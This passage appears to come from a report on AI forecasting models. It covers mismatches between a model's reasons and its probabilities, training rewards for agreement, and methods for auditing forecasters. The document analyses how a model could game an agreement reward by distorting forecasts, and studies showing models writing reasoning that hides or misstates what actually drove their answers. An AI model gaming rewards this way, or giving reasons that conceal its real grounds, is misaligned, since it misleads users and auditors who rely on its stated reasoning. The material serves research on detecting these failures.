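3. **Check related questions.** The same author gave a 30% chance of a strike before 1 February. Any such strike also happens before 1 March, so the two forecasts conflict. The smallest coherent change would set both to 25%, still far below what the text implies.
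4. **Return the forecast.** The organiser mentions both conflicts and asks which numbers the author stands behind and what past cases they rest on. She replies that she started from a base rate of 10% for pay disputes in the city and didn't write it down. Working it through, she judges that her evidence multiplies the odds by six, from 0.111 to 0.667, which gives 40%. Asked for the best reason why 40% might be wrong, she points out that this union walked out the last three times, and settles on 45%. She also removes "more likely than not" from the text.
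5. **If she doesn't reply, get a fresh forecast.** A colleague who hasn't seen hers says 60%. The average of the two is 40%.
6. **If nobody is available, reduce its weight.** The organiser counts the 20% as half a forecast, and drops it only if the author has a record of unexplained mismatches.

The group's result would be:

| Action | Mean | Median | Brier score of the mean if there is a strike | Brier score of the mean if there is none |
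|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 65% | 0.176 | 0.336 |
| Author revises to 45% | 63% | 65% | 0.137 | 0.397 |
| Average with a fresh forecast | 62% | 65% | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| Half weight | 62.2% | 65% | 0.143 | 0.387 |
| Drop | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.106 | 0.456 |

Halving the forecast's weight changes the group's mean almost as much as the author's reply does, and takes no time. An organiser who needs only the group's number gains little from writing to her, especially if they use the median. Someone relying on her forecast alone gains much more, because her reply moves it from 20% to 45% and leaves it with reasons that match.

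Her reply could also have shown that the other four forecasts were the ones to send back, for example if she had written that a court had banned strikes until April. Dropping her forecast would then have raised the mean from 58% to 67.5% for a very unlikely event.

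## Rewarding agreement between reasons and forecast in training

Developers who train their own forecasting models could try to prevent mismatches instead of correcting them one at a time. The obvious way is to give the model extra reward in training whenever its reasons and forecast agree. Such rewards have made models more consistent and somewhat more accurate at answering questions about images and video. They are riskier in forecasting, because a model can earn the reward by changing a good forecast to match bad reasons.

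### How a model learns from resolved questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In forecasting, the task is to give probabilities for an event whose outcome the developers already know, using only information from before it resolved. *AlphaBet*, a system from October 2026, follows the current recipe. Its developers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All the forecast dates fell after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Training on a question works like this:

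1. The model makes sixteen separate attempts at the question as of a given date. In each one it searches an archive of earlier news, reads articles, runs calculations and writes out its reasoning. It ends with a probability for every possible outcome.
2. A program scores the probabilities against the actual outcome. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, minus a penalty for badly formatted answers and for calls to tools that don't exist.
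3. The program subtracts the average reward of the sixteen attempts from the reward of each one.
4. Training makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt more likely, and everything in a below-average attempt less likely. The same adjustment applies to the reasoning, the searches and the final probabilities.

On 230 later events, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look high because *AlphaBet* adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast. When the developers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model still scored about 0.06 better, so much of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding better evidence.

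Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning supports the number. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the bus strike question, and the text of all four argues that a strike is likely. The table gives the adjustment for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group's average:

| Forecast of a strike | Adjustment if there is no strike | Adjustment if there is a strike |
|---|---|---|
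| 80% | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| 70% | −0.11 | +0.14 |
| 60% | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 20% | +0.34 | −0.41 |

If the drivers stay at work, the attempt that forecast 20% scores best. Training then makes all of its text more likely, including an argument that the drivers would strike, which turned out to be wrong. If they do strike, training makes the same argument less likely even though it was right. Over thousands of questions, such errors partly cancel out, but only for text that affects the forecast number. The reward doesn't train the model to improve text that has no effect on it.

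A single outcome is a noisy signal even for training the forecast probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of one in six: if it happens, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward and the correct forecast earns a poor one. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models can therefore earn higher rewards by moving their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, whether or not their research supports such confidence. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can also train a model to write reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

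*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* offers some evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. It checked 150 runs by leading AI agents on 30 Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Runs with errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest difference, but a reward based on those outcomes would have done little to discourage the errors.

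### Adding an agreement term

*AlphaBet*'s reward is a sum, so a developer could easily add a penalty for forecasts that contradict their written reasons. A second model would read each attempt's reasons and forecast and judge whether they conflict.

One version of *AlphaBet* already includes a narrow check of this kind. The model keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next, with its current probabilities and a list of facts, each labelled with the outcomes it supports or rules out. The format penalty applies if the probabilities in the notebook differ from those in the answer, but it doesn't check whether the facts support the forecast. A notebook with five facts in favour of a strike and none against would pass with a forecast of 20%, as long as the answer also gave 20%.

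*AlphaBet* proves that its format penalty doesn't change which forecasts are best, provided an optimal forecaster can pass every check. The notebook check meets that condition because copying a number is easy. An agreement penalty could in principle meet it too, because a model with an accurate forecast of 40% can write reasons that support 40%.

However, the proof applies only to the best possible model, not to how a model changes during training. Changing one number may be easier in training than changing several paragraphs. The condition also fails if the judge penalises sound rationales. For example, the judge might count four facts in favour of a strike and overlook the low base rate that outweighs them.

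### When a false number pays

Entering q instead of the true estimate p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. This penalty is the only incentive to report the true estimate, and it is very small near 50%.

Suppose the model's text argues for a strike, but the evidence it has gathered supports a forecast of 40%. A judge imposes a penalty L on any forecast below 50% that accompanies such a text. Entering 40% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24 and incurs the penalty, for a total of 0.24 + L. Entering 50% gives 0.25 and no penalty. The false number therefore pays whenever L is more than 0.01. For any p below 50%, the threshold is (0.5 − p)²:

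| Forecast that the evidence supports | Penalty above which 50% pays | The same on *AlphaBet*'s doubled scale |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A developer could easily exceed these thresholds by accident. When *AlphaBet* runs without a notebook, the format penalty for the answer is based on three equally weighted checks, and failing all of them gives a penalty of 1. If a developer added agreement as a fourth check, the penalty for failing it would be 0.25. If the text argued for a strike, a forecast of 50% would then earn a higher reward than an honest one whenever the evidence supported a probability between about 15% and 50%. The mismatch would disappear, and a reader would see a cautious 50% beside a moderate argument, with no sign that the evidence supported, for example, 20%.

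A penalty that grows with the gap avoids the sudden jump to 50%, but it distorts every mismatched forecast. If the judge derives an implied forecast m from the text, and the penalty on a stated forecast q is k(q − m)², a model that believes the probability is p earns the most by stating (p + km) ÷ (1 + k). With p at 40% and m at 70%, that is 55% when k is 1 and about 43% when k is 0.1.

The model doesn't need a private belief for this to happen. Among the attempts whose written reasons favour a strike, those that end with a forecast of 50% earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common. Forecasting models respond to subtle changes in the reward. The standard version of the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also divides each adjustment by the spread of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet*'s developers proved that this step can change which probability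 earns the most reward, and left it out. When they restored it as a test, the model became overconfident and its Brier score was 0.763 instead of 0.673. Unusable answers caused part of the difference, but the outcome the model rated likeliest was correct about as often as before.

The model can also avoid the penalty by rewriting its reasons. This helps if the new text gives the real grounds for 40%, such as a base rate the model used but didn't mention. But a model that first produces 40% and then generates an argument to fit it earns the same reward. A model that writes only that a strike is "possible" might earn it too, because that word implies no particular number. More generally, training a model to write reasoning that satisfies a checker can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

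### Results on images and video

Researchers have tried rewarding models for consistent reasoning on image and video questions that each have one right answer. The three systems described here started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, and the researchers compared each with a version trained only to give right answers.

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, asked a model what a person in a video should do next. After ordinary training, its reasoning might recommend moving a golf ball to the tee while its answer was to hit the ball with a club. In their system, a slowly updated copy of the model calculates how likely the answer is given the reasoning. A correct answer earns a bonus if that likelihood is close to or above the group's average. Wrong answers never earn the bonus, even when the reasoning supports them.

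Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, keep the model's reasoning, shuffle the answer options and ask the model to choose again. The model gets a bonus of 1 if both choices are right, 0.9 if only one is right, and 0.3 if it makes the same wrong choice twice. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, adding the 0.3 reward for repeating a wrong choice raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6%, but a reward of 0.5 lowered it to 62.9%.

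In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded good reasoning steps instead of agreement itself. For each problem, they collected eight solutions, kept the ones with the right answer, and had a language model list the steps that those solutions shared. In training, part of the model's reward depended on its answer and part on the share of these steps that its reasoning contained. The method produced lists of three or four steps for 67% of the training problems.

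The table shows how often the answer conflicted with the reasoning, and how accuracy changed:

| Test | Mismatches before reinforcement learning | After rewarding right answers only | With the extra reward | Accuracy without and with the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, planning from video | not reported | 42.1% | 17.6% | 46.7% → 53.4% (hardest questions) |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 14.8% | 18.7% | 12.5% | 70.4% → 71.5% |
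| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 17.7% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 60.8% → 65.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, five benchmarks | 3.8% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

Jia and colleagues' figures are lower because they include only correct answers that conflicted with their reasoning. Among all answers to one set of maths problems, the mismatch rate stayed above 20% and rose during ordinary training, but was about 10% with the extra reward.

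Rewarding only right answers made mismatches more common in both studies that measured them before reinforcement learning. The extra rewards for agreement reversed that increase, but on MMVU they brought mismatches to little below their original level. Huang and colleagues chose the size of their bonuses using MMVU, so their reported accuracy gain on it is probably somewhat too high, although even their worst setting beat ordinary training.

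These rates depend on the judgments of language models. Jia and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 100 answers and found recall over 85% and precision over 90%. That recall is higher than Santano's scanner achieved on its test transcripts. But if 10% to 20% of the answers were mismatched, the recall figure is based on only ten to twenty cases. The figure also applies to the judge that measured the results, not the one that gave the rewards in training.

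Chen and colleagues tested several versions of their system, and the most consistent one was not the most accurate:

| Version | Answers consistent with reasoning | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| The same, without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| Bonus for right answers that the reasoning supports well | 82.4% | 53.4% |
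| Bonus when the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 86.4% | 49.4% |

Removing the drift penalty accounted for about half of the final system's gain in consistency and over two-thirds of its gain in accuracy. The agreement bonus contributed the remaining 2.1 points of accuracy. The version in the last row was the most consistent but was less accurate than the one with no bonus, so a developer who chose a system by its mismatch rate would have picked the wrong one. Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the randomness of having the copy generate a new answer each time.

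### Adapting the reward to forecasts

Agreement rewards probably improved accuracy on these tasks because the reasoning was usually better than the answer. Huang and colleagues tested an existing model, Video-R1-7B, on MMVU. Its reasoning was correct but its answer wrong in 18.4% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 2.5%. Changing the answer to match the reasoning would therefore correct about seven errors for each one it caused. In the Good Judgment Open experiment, however, all four models' forecasts were more accurate than their arguments, so changing the forecasts to match the arguments would have made them less accurate.

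Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding agreement only among equally accurate answers, but that is harder when the answer is a probability, because a forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong. Giving the bonus to attempts that score above their group's average would encourage exaggeration. If the evidence supports 40% and most attempts forecast 40%, an attempt that forecasts 35% beats the average whenever there is no strike, which is 60% of the time. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0025.

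Comparing attempts that give nearly the same number is safer. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts forecast about 30%, and only one includes text describing a strike as unlikely. That attempt could gain 0.03 while the other three lose 0.01 each. These adjustments add up to zero, so they don't raise the average reward for forecasting 30%. However, an attempt whose written reasons point to a strike could still avoid the deduction by forecasting 60%.

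A developer can partly protect the number by applying the agreement term only to the text. *AlphaBet* uses one adjustment for everything the model writes, but the program could use the Brier score for the whole attempt and add the agreement term only for the reasoning. Because the model writes the text first, emphatic text may still move the number in the same direction. Full protection requires the model to forecast first and explain the fixed number afterwards. That explanation might help a reader who wants to know what would justify 30%, but it couldn't show how the model arrived at 30%.

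A third option is to filter the training data. The developer collects forecasts with reasons, drops those whose reasons don't match the forecast, and trains the model to imitate the rest. This doesn't directly reward the model for changing its forecasts, but the selection can still bias it. Suppose ten attempts at one question include six forecasts of 20% and four of 70%, for an average of 40%. If three of the 20% forecasts come with alarming reasons and the filter drops them, the average of the rest is 49%. The model would learn to forecast higher only because of how the reasons for some low forecasts were worded. Comparing the average forecast on each question before and after filtering would reveal the problem.

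In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy that requires no judge. They use "think-answer mismatch" to mean flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer, or sound reasoning that leads to a wrong one, and they treat both as random errors in the reward. If only one of eight attempts at a maths problem is right, that one may have been lucky, so their method gives the whole group less weight or ignores it. Their method was 2.2 to 2.5 points more accurate on maths benchmarks than a similar method, but they did not report whether mismatches became rarer.

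Their method is poorly suited to forecasting because it assumes that luck affects each attempt separately, but all attempts at a forecasting question share the same outcome. If an unlikely strike happens, every attempt that sensibly forecast 10% does badly, and comparing the attempts doesn't reveal that anything unusual happened.

### The missing test on forecasts

No published experiment appears to have tested a reward for agreement between a forecast and its stated reasons. The closest is *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, in which a judge model scores each stage of a forecaster's research on fifteen criteria without seeing the outcome. The criteria cover searches, sources and record-keeping, as well as how the evidence leads to the forecast and whether the probability has a defensible basis. Fabricated facts and other serious errors receive a reward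 of −1.

Training with this reward improved a 35-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. The same reward with a different training algorithm gave smaller improvements, to 0.176 and 0.160. Rewarding the quality of research can therefore improve forecasts even when the reward ignores the outcome. The researchers did not report results from training without the agreement criteria, or count mismatches between reasons and forecasts before and after training, so the contribution of those criteria is unknown.

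Leaving out the outcome also removes the (p − q)² loss that discourages a false number. The researchers prove that such a reward trains the forecaster the same way on average as the final score would, but only if the judge's ratings match the forecaster's expected final score. Agreement between reasons and forecast doesn't ensure that match. For example, the 72% forecast of a strike by Nigerian lecturers followed from its reasons and still had a Brier score of 0.52.

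A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same resolved questions, one with an agreement reward and one without. Both copies would then forecast later events, and a judge not used in training would count the mismatches between their reasons and forecasts. Researchers should also compare the two copies' forecasts on each question. If the rewarded copy often gives 50% or slightly more where the other gives 20% to 40%, and its Brier score is worse on those questions, it is achieving agreement by giving less accurate forecasts.

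## Using mismatches to audit a forecaster

An auditor can measure a forecaster's mismatch rate, the share of forecasts that disagree with their rationales, before any of the questions resolve. Karvetski and colleagues note that a track record of accuracy takes weeks or months to build, that measures such as the size of a forecaster's updates require repeated forecasts, and that cognitive tests require a separate session. Rationales are usually already available, so an auditor can check a new forecaster or bot in its first week.

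Rationales can also reveal faults that barely affect the average score. Suppose a faulty form reverses 1% of forecasts, turning 5% into 95%. If 5% was the correct probability each time, the average Brier score worsens by only about 0.008. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, it would take about 4,000 resolved forecasts to distinguish that difference from chance. Someone who read 500 rationales would find about five that flatly contradict their forecasts.

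A high mismatch rate is a reason to check the entry form, how a bot combines its runs, or whether the forecaster often changes the number without changing the text. A low rate is weaker evidence of quality, because a forecaster who misunderstands the subject can still write reasons that match the number. Training that rewards agreement between the two can also lower the rate without improving the forecasts.

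### The audit procedure

1. **Sample at random within each type of question.** Picking forecasts that look odd would inflate the rate. If 6 of 300 forecasts have confirmed mismatches, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Finding none in 300 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.
2. **Score blind.** The scorer writes down the range of probabilities that the text implies before seeing the forecast. Rationales without a conclusion need their own count, or forecasters could lower their rate by never stating one.
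3. **Use a second scorer.** This person checks every flagged forecast, mixed with some unflagged ones so that the flags don't influence the result.
4. **Compare rates by question type and over time.** Direction and size mismatches should stay separate.
5. **Follow up when questions resolve.** For each confirmed mismatch, the auditor calculates the Brier score of the entered forecast and of the implied one.

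One scorer is not enough if the task involves much judgement. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), fifteen people used a rubric based on ICD 203 to rate the reasoning in 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Even after training, the reliability of one person's ratings was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters and 0.61 for three, and *Better Together* recommends at least three. Dropping the criterion on the use of visual information raised the reliability for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Checking whether a number contradicts a text is a narrower task than rating the reasoning, so two scorers may be enough, but the auditor should measure how well they agree.

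Finding out whether the numbers or the reasons are more accurate takes a long time. In the earlier example of forecasters who enter 20% beside reasons that imply 70%, the entered forecasts were better than those implied by the reasons by 0.05 Brier points on average. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 400 resolved mismatches. A small audit can find a fault in the process much sooner.

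### How many flags are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Assume that 1% of 10,000 forecasts contain a true error, and that a detector catches 85% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound forecasts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| No error | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

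Only 85 of the 580 flags (about 15%) are real. An auditor who reported the 5.8% flag rate as the error rate would overstate it almost sixfold, and one who dropped every flagged forecast would discard nearly six sound forecasts for each bad one. The flags still save work, because an auditor can find most of the errors in 10,000 forecasts by reading only 580.

A second scorer helps if their mistakes are independent of the first scorer's. If the second scorer has the same error rates and reads only the 580 flagged forecasts, they confirm 72 of the real errors and about 25 of the false alarms, so 74% of the confirmed flags are real. But two scorers often misread the same vague sentence. If the second scorer repeats half of the false alarms, only 23% of the confirmed flags are real. A person or a different model is therefore a better second scorer than another run of the same model.

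An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the true rate of mismatches without checking every flag. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.058 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for the correction and its confidence interval.

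When errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumes a rate of 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate more than doubles, to 2.2%. If the auditor assumes 6%, the estimate falls below zero. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 forecasts known to be sound.

The assumed error rates are plausible for a strong model on a clear task, although the six-subtype scanner caught only 71% of its test cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of scientific reviewers' comments were similar. The model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94 (3%). A test of that size would be too small for this audit, because three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. With 580 flags in 10,000, the true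 error rate could then be from zero to about 6%.

The auditor can estimate the catch rate by reversing the numbers in sound forecasts and counting how many of these planted errors are caught. With 200 planted errors, an estimate of 85% would be accurate to within about five points. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the real catch rate is probably lower.

Comparisons between forecasters need the same care. Suppose two bots both have a true error rate of 1%, but one writes vaguely, so the detector wrongly flags 8% of its sound forecasts, compared with 5% of the other's. The flag rates are then 8.8% and 5.8%, and the vague bot looks about 50% more error-prone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both flag rates with the same assumed detector error rates can put the models in the wrong order. The auditor should test the detector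 separately on each forecaster's writing. For comparisons over time, rescoring the same old rationales each month would show whether the detector has changed.

A flag rate near zero doesn't show that errors are rare if the detector misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught about a fifth of the known error patterns in automated customer transactions. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, which left no way to calculate the error rate from its flags.

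### Removing and inventing evidence

Even a perfect detector of mismatches would miss forecasts whose stated reasons match the number but had little influence on it. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues looked for such cases in models that the company Eternis had trained for forecasting. The models answered each question briefly, for example with the name of a court, and gave the probability that their answer was right.

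In the evidence-removal test, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 354 questions with news articles in the prompt. The researchers removed one article at a time, ran each version of the prompt three times and compared the average probabilities. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt.

Of the 1,303 removals, 460 moved the probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put every case in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

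An invented example shows why a mismatch check would miss this:

> Rationale: "The company has improved its offer and a mediator arrives on Monday, so a strike is unlikely."  
> Forecast: 25%

Suppose the prompt also contained an article about the union's empty strike fund, and removing it raises the forecast from 25% to 40% without changing the rationale. Both forecasts match the rationale, because "unlikely" covers both numbers under ICD 203. But the article lowered the forecast by 15 points, and the rationale never mentions it.

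The 23% figure is rough. Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the text by word and character overlap, which can miss a change to one decisive clause and exaggerate a harmless rewording. Five points is also a low threshold for averages of three runs. If the probability typically varied by about 6.5 points from run to run, chance alone would produce roughly as many shifts above five points as they found. Some of the 107 cases may therefore reflect random variation rather than hidden influence.

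The invented-evidence test gave a more favourable result. Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, then added it to the prompt. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on another 15%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article influenced it. That count is lenient, because a question counted as disclosed if the model mentioned the article in any one of three runs. Counting each run separately raises the figure to 3.8%.

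Sarfati and colleagues caution against comparing the 2.9% with the 23%, because the two rates have different denominators. The tests also differ in what the model has to disclose. A made-up article with a surprising claim is easy to mention, while a real article may only slightly strengthen what the others already suggest. The 81% is probably more worrying for an auditor, because those forecasts followed from stated reasons that were false, and a mismatch check would pass them.

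### Reading a model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model's answer would be right. They then checked whether the probe's prediction changed when they removed or added an article.

It tracked changes in the stated probability better than the text did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.22, although the 0.57 covers both removed and invented articles and the 0.22 covers only removals. It also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed.

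"Lie detector" is too strong a name for Sarfati and colleagues' probe, because it detects a change in how likely the answer is to be right, not an intention to hide something. It also doesn't identify the article responsible. The probe was useful for judging confidence. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, its answers were right only 70% of the time, and the probe's probabilities were much closer to the actual frequencies. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most auditors of commercial models don't have.

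Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give a reason not to rely too heavily on activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is compatible with Sarfati and colleagues' result, because they compared readings from before and after a change. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had to work out the cause from the original prompt, and the cause is usually what an auditor wants to know.

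### Forcing an answer before the reasoning

For the last test, Sarfati and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty block where its reasoning would normally go, so that it had to answer immediately, and compared these answers with its usual ones.

On 67% of the main test questions, the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning. The figures were 64% and 56% on two sets of questions from other sources. Stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model reached the right answer after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

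So for most of these questions, the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasons. The reasons may still describe what influenced the answer, since the model had already read the articles. But a reader can't assume that the written steps led to an answer the model would have given without them.

These results come from small, specialised models that received their articles in the prompt. A forecasting agent that searches for its own news can't base its answer on evidence it hasn't found yet, so its reasoning may matter more, at least while it decides what to look up.

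### Evidence from larger models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the full set of tests on a leading general-purpose model making forecasts. The closest work on forced answers is *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly required recall, probes and forced answers revealed the final choice long before the text did. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe showed over 90% confidence in an answer before the model began reasoning, but the model still went through all four options three times.

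On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer developed along with its written reasoning, which suggests that the model used the reasoning to reach its answer. GPT-OSS showed a larger gap between the two on these questions, but a smaller gap than it showed on recall questions. On recall questions, the largest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on its answers earliest, so a more capable model may need its written reasoning less often. Nobody has shown whether forecasting is more like recall or more like answering difficult science questions.

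Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in three models with 14 to 26 billion parameters. The answer usually became stable after one particular sentence, often around the middle of the reasoning. They changed 20% of the numbers in one model's maths reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before that point, and in 95% when they came after it. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the work, but this had little effect on the answer. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a closing "let me double-check". The study left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so it can't show how often reasoning is unnecessary.

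*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the tasks resemble forecasts, such as predicting whether an employee will soon leave. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the predicting models' errors, so the explanations contained information about how the tested models decide.

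However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoided active intervention. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. Each answer could agree with its own explanation, so an auditor would have to compare the two answers to find the problem.

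Evidence is mixed on whether larger models give more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that explanations became about 12 percentage points more faithful with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues saw improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. The studies also use different tests, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard for faithfulness to check them against.

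*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models that were told to forecast past events using only information from before a set date. Models trained for extended reasoning wrote the text that best respected that date, yet their forecasts differed most from those of models that had no information about the outcomes. A forecast that matches its reasons may therefore still rely on the outcome, because a model can write acceptable reasons for an answer it already has.

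### Adding a removal test

An auditor can look for this problem without access to a language model's internals by changing the prompt and rerunning the forecast. Karvonen and colleagues automated such experiments for $1 to $2 per investigation. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

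The auditor could take 100 forecasts that match their reasons and run three versions of each prompt: the original, one without the article that the rationale relies on most, and one without an article it never mentions. Running each version ten times would take 3,000 runs. If the probability typically varies by ten points between runs, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a shift of ten points would usually be more than chance. The reasons are suspect if the forecast depends on the unmentioned article but not on the cited one. The auditor has to check for duplicates first, because removing one of two articles that report the same fact may change nothing even if that fact decided the forecast. The test doesn't work on people, because they can't forget an article they have read.

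Developers can also design forecasters that are easier to audit. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has models such as GPT-5.4 state a base probability and then a separate adjustment for each factor. *LEAP* (2026) has a language model judge each piece of evidence separately and combines the judgements with a statistical model, so an auditor can see how much each piece contributed. The language model could still base a judgement on something it doesn't mention, so the judgements need removal tests too.
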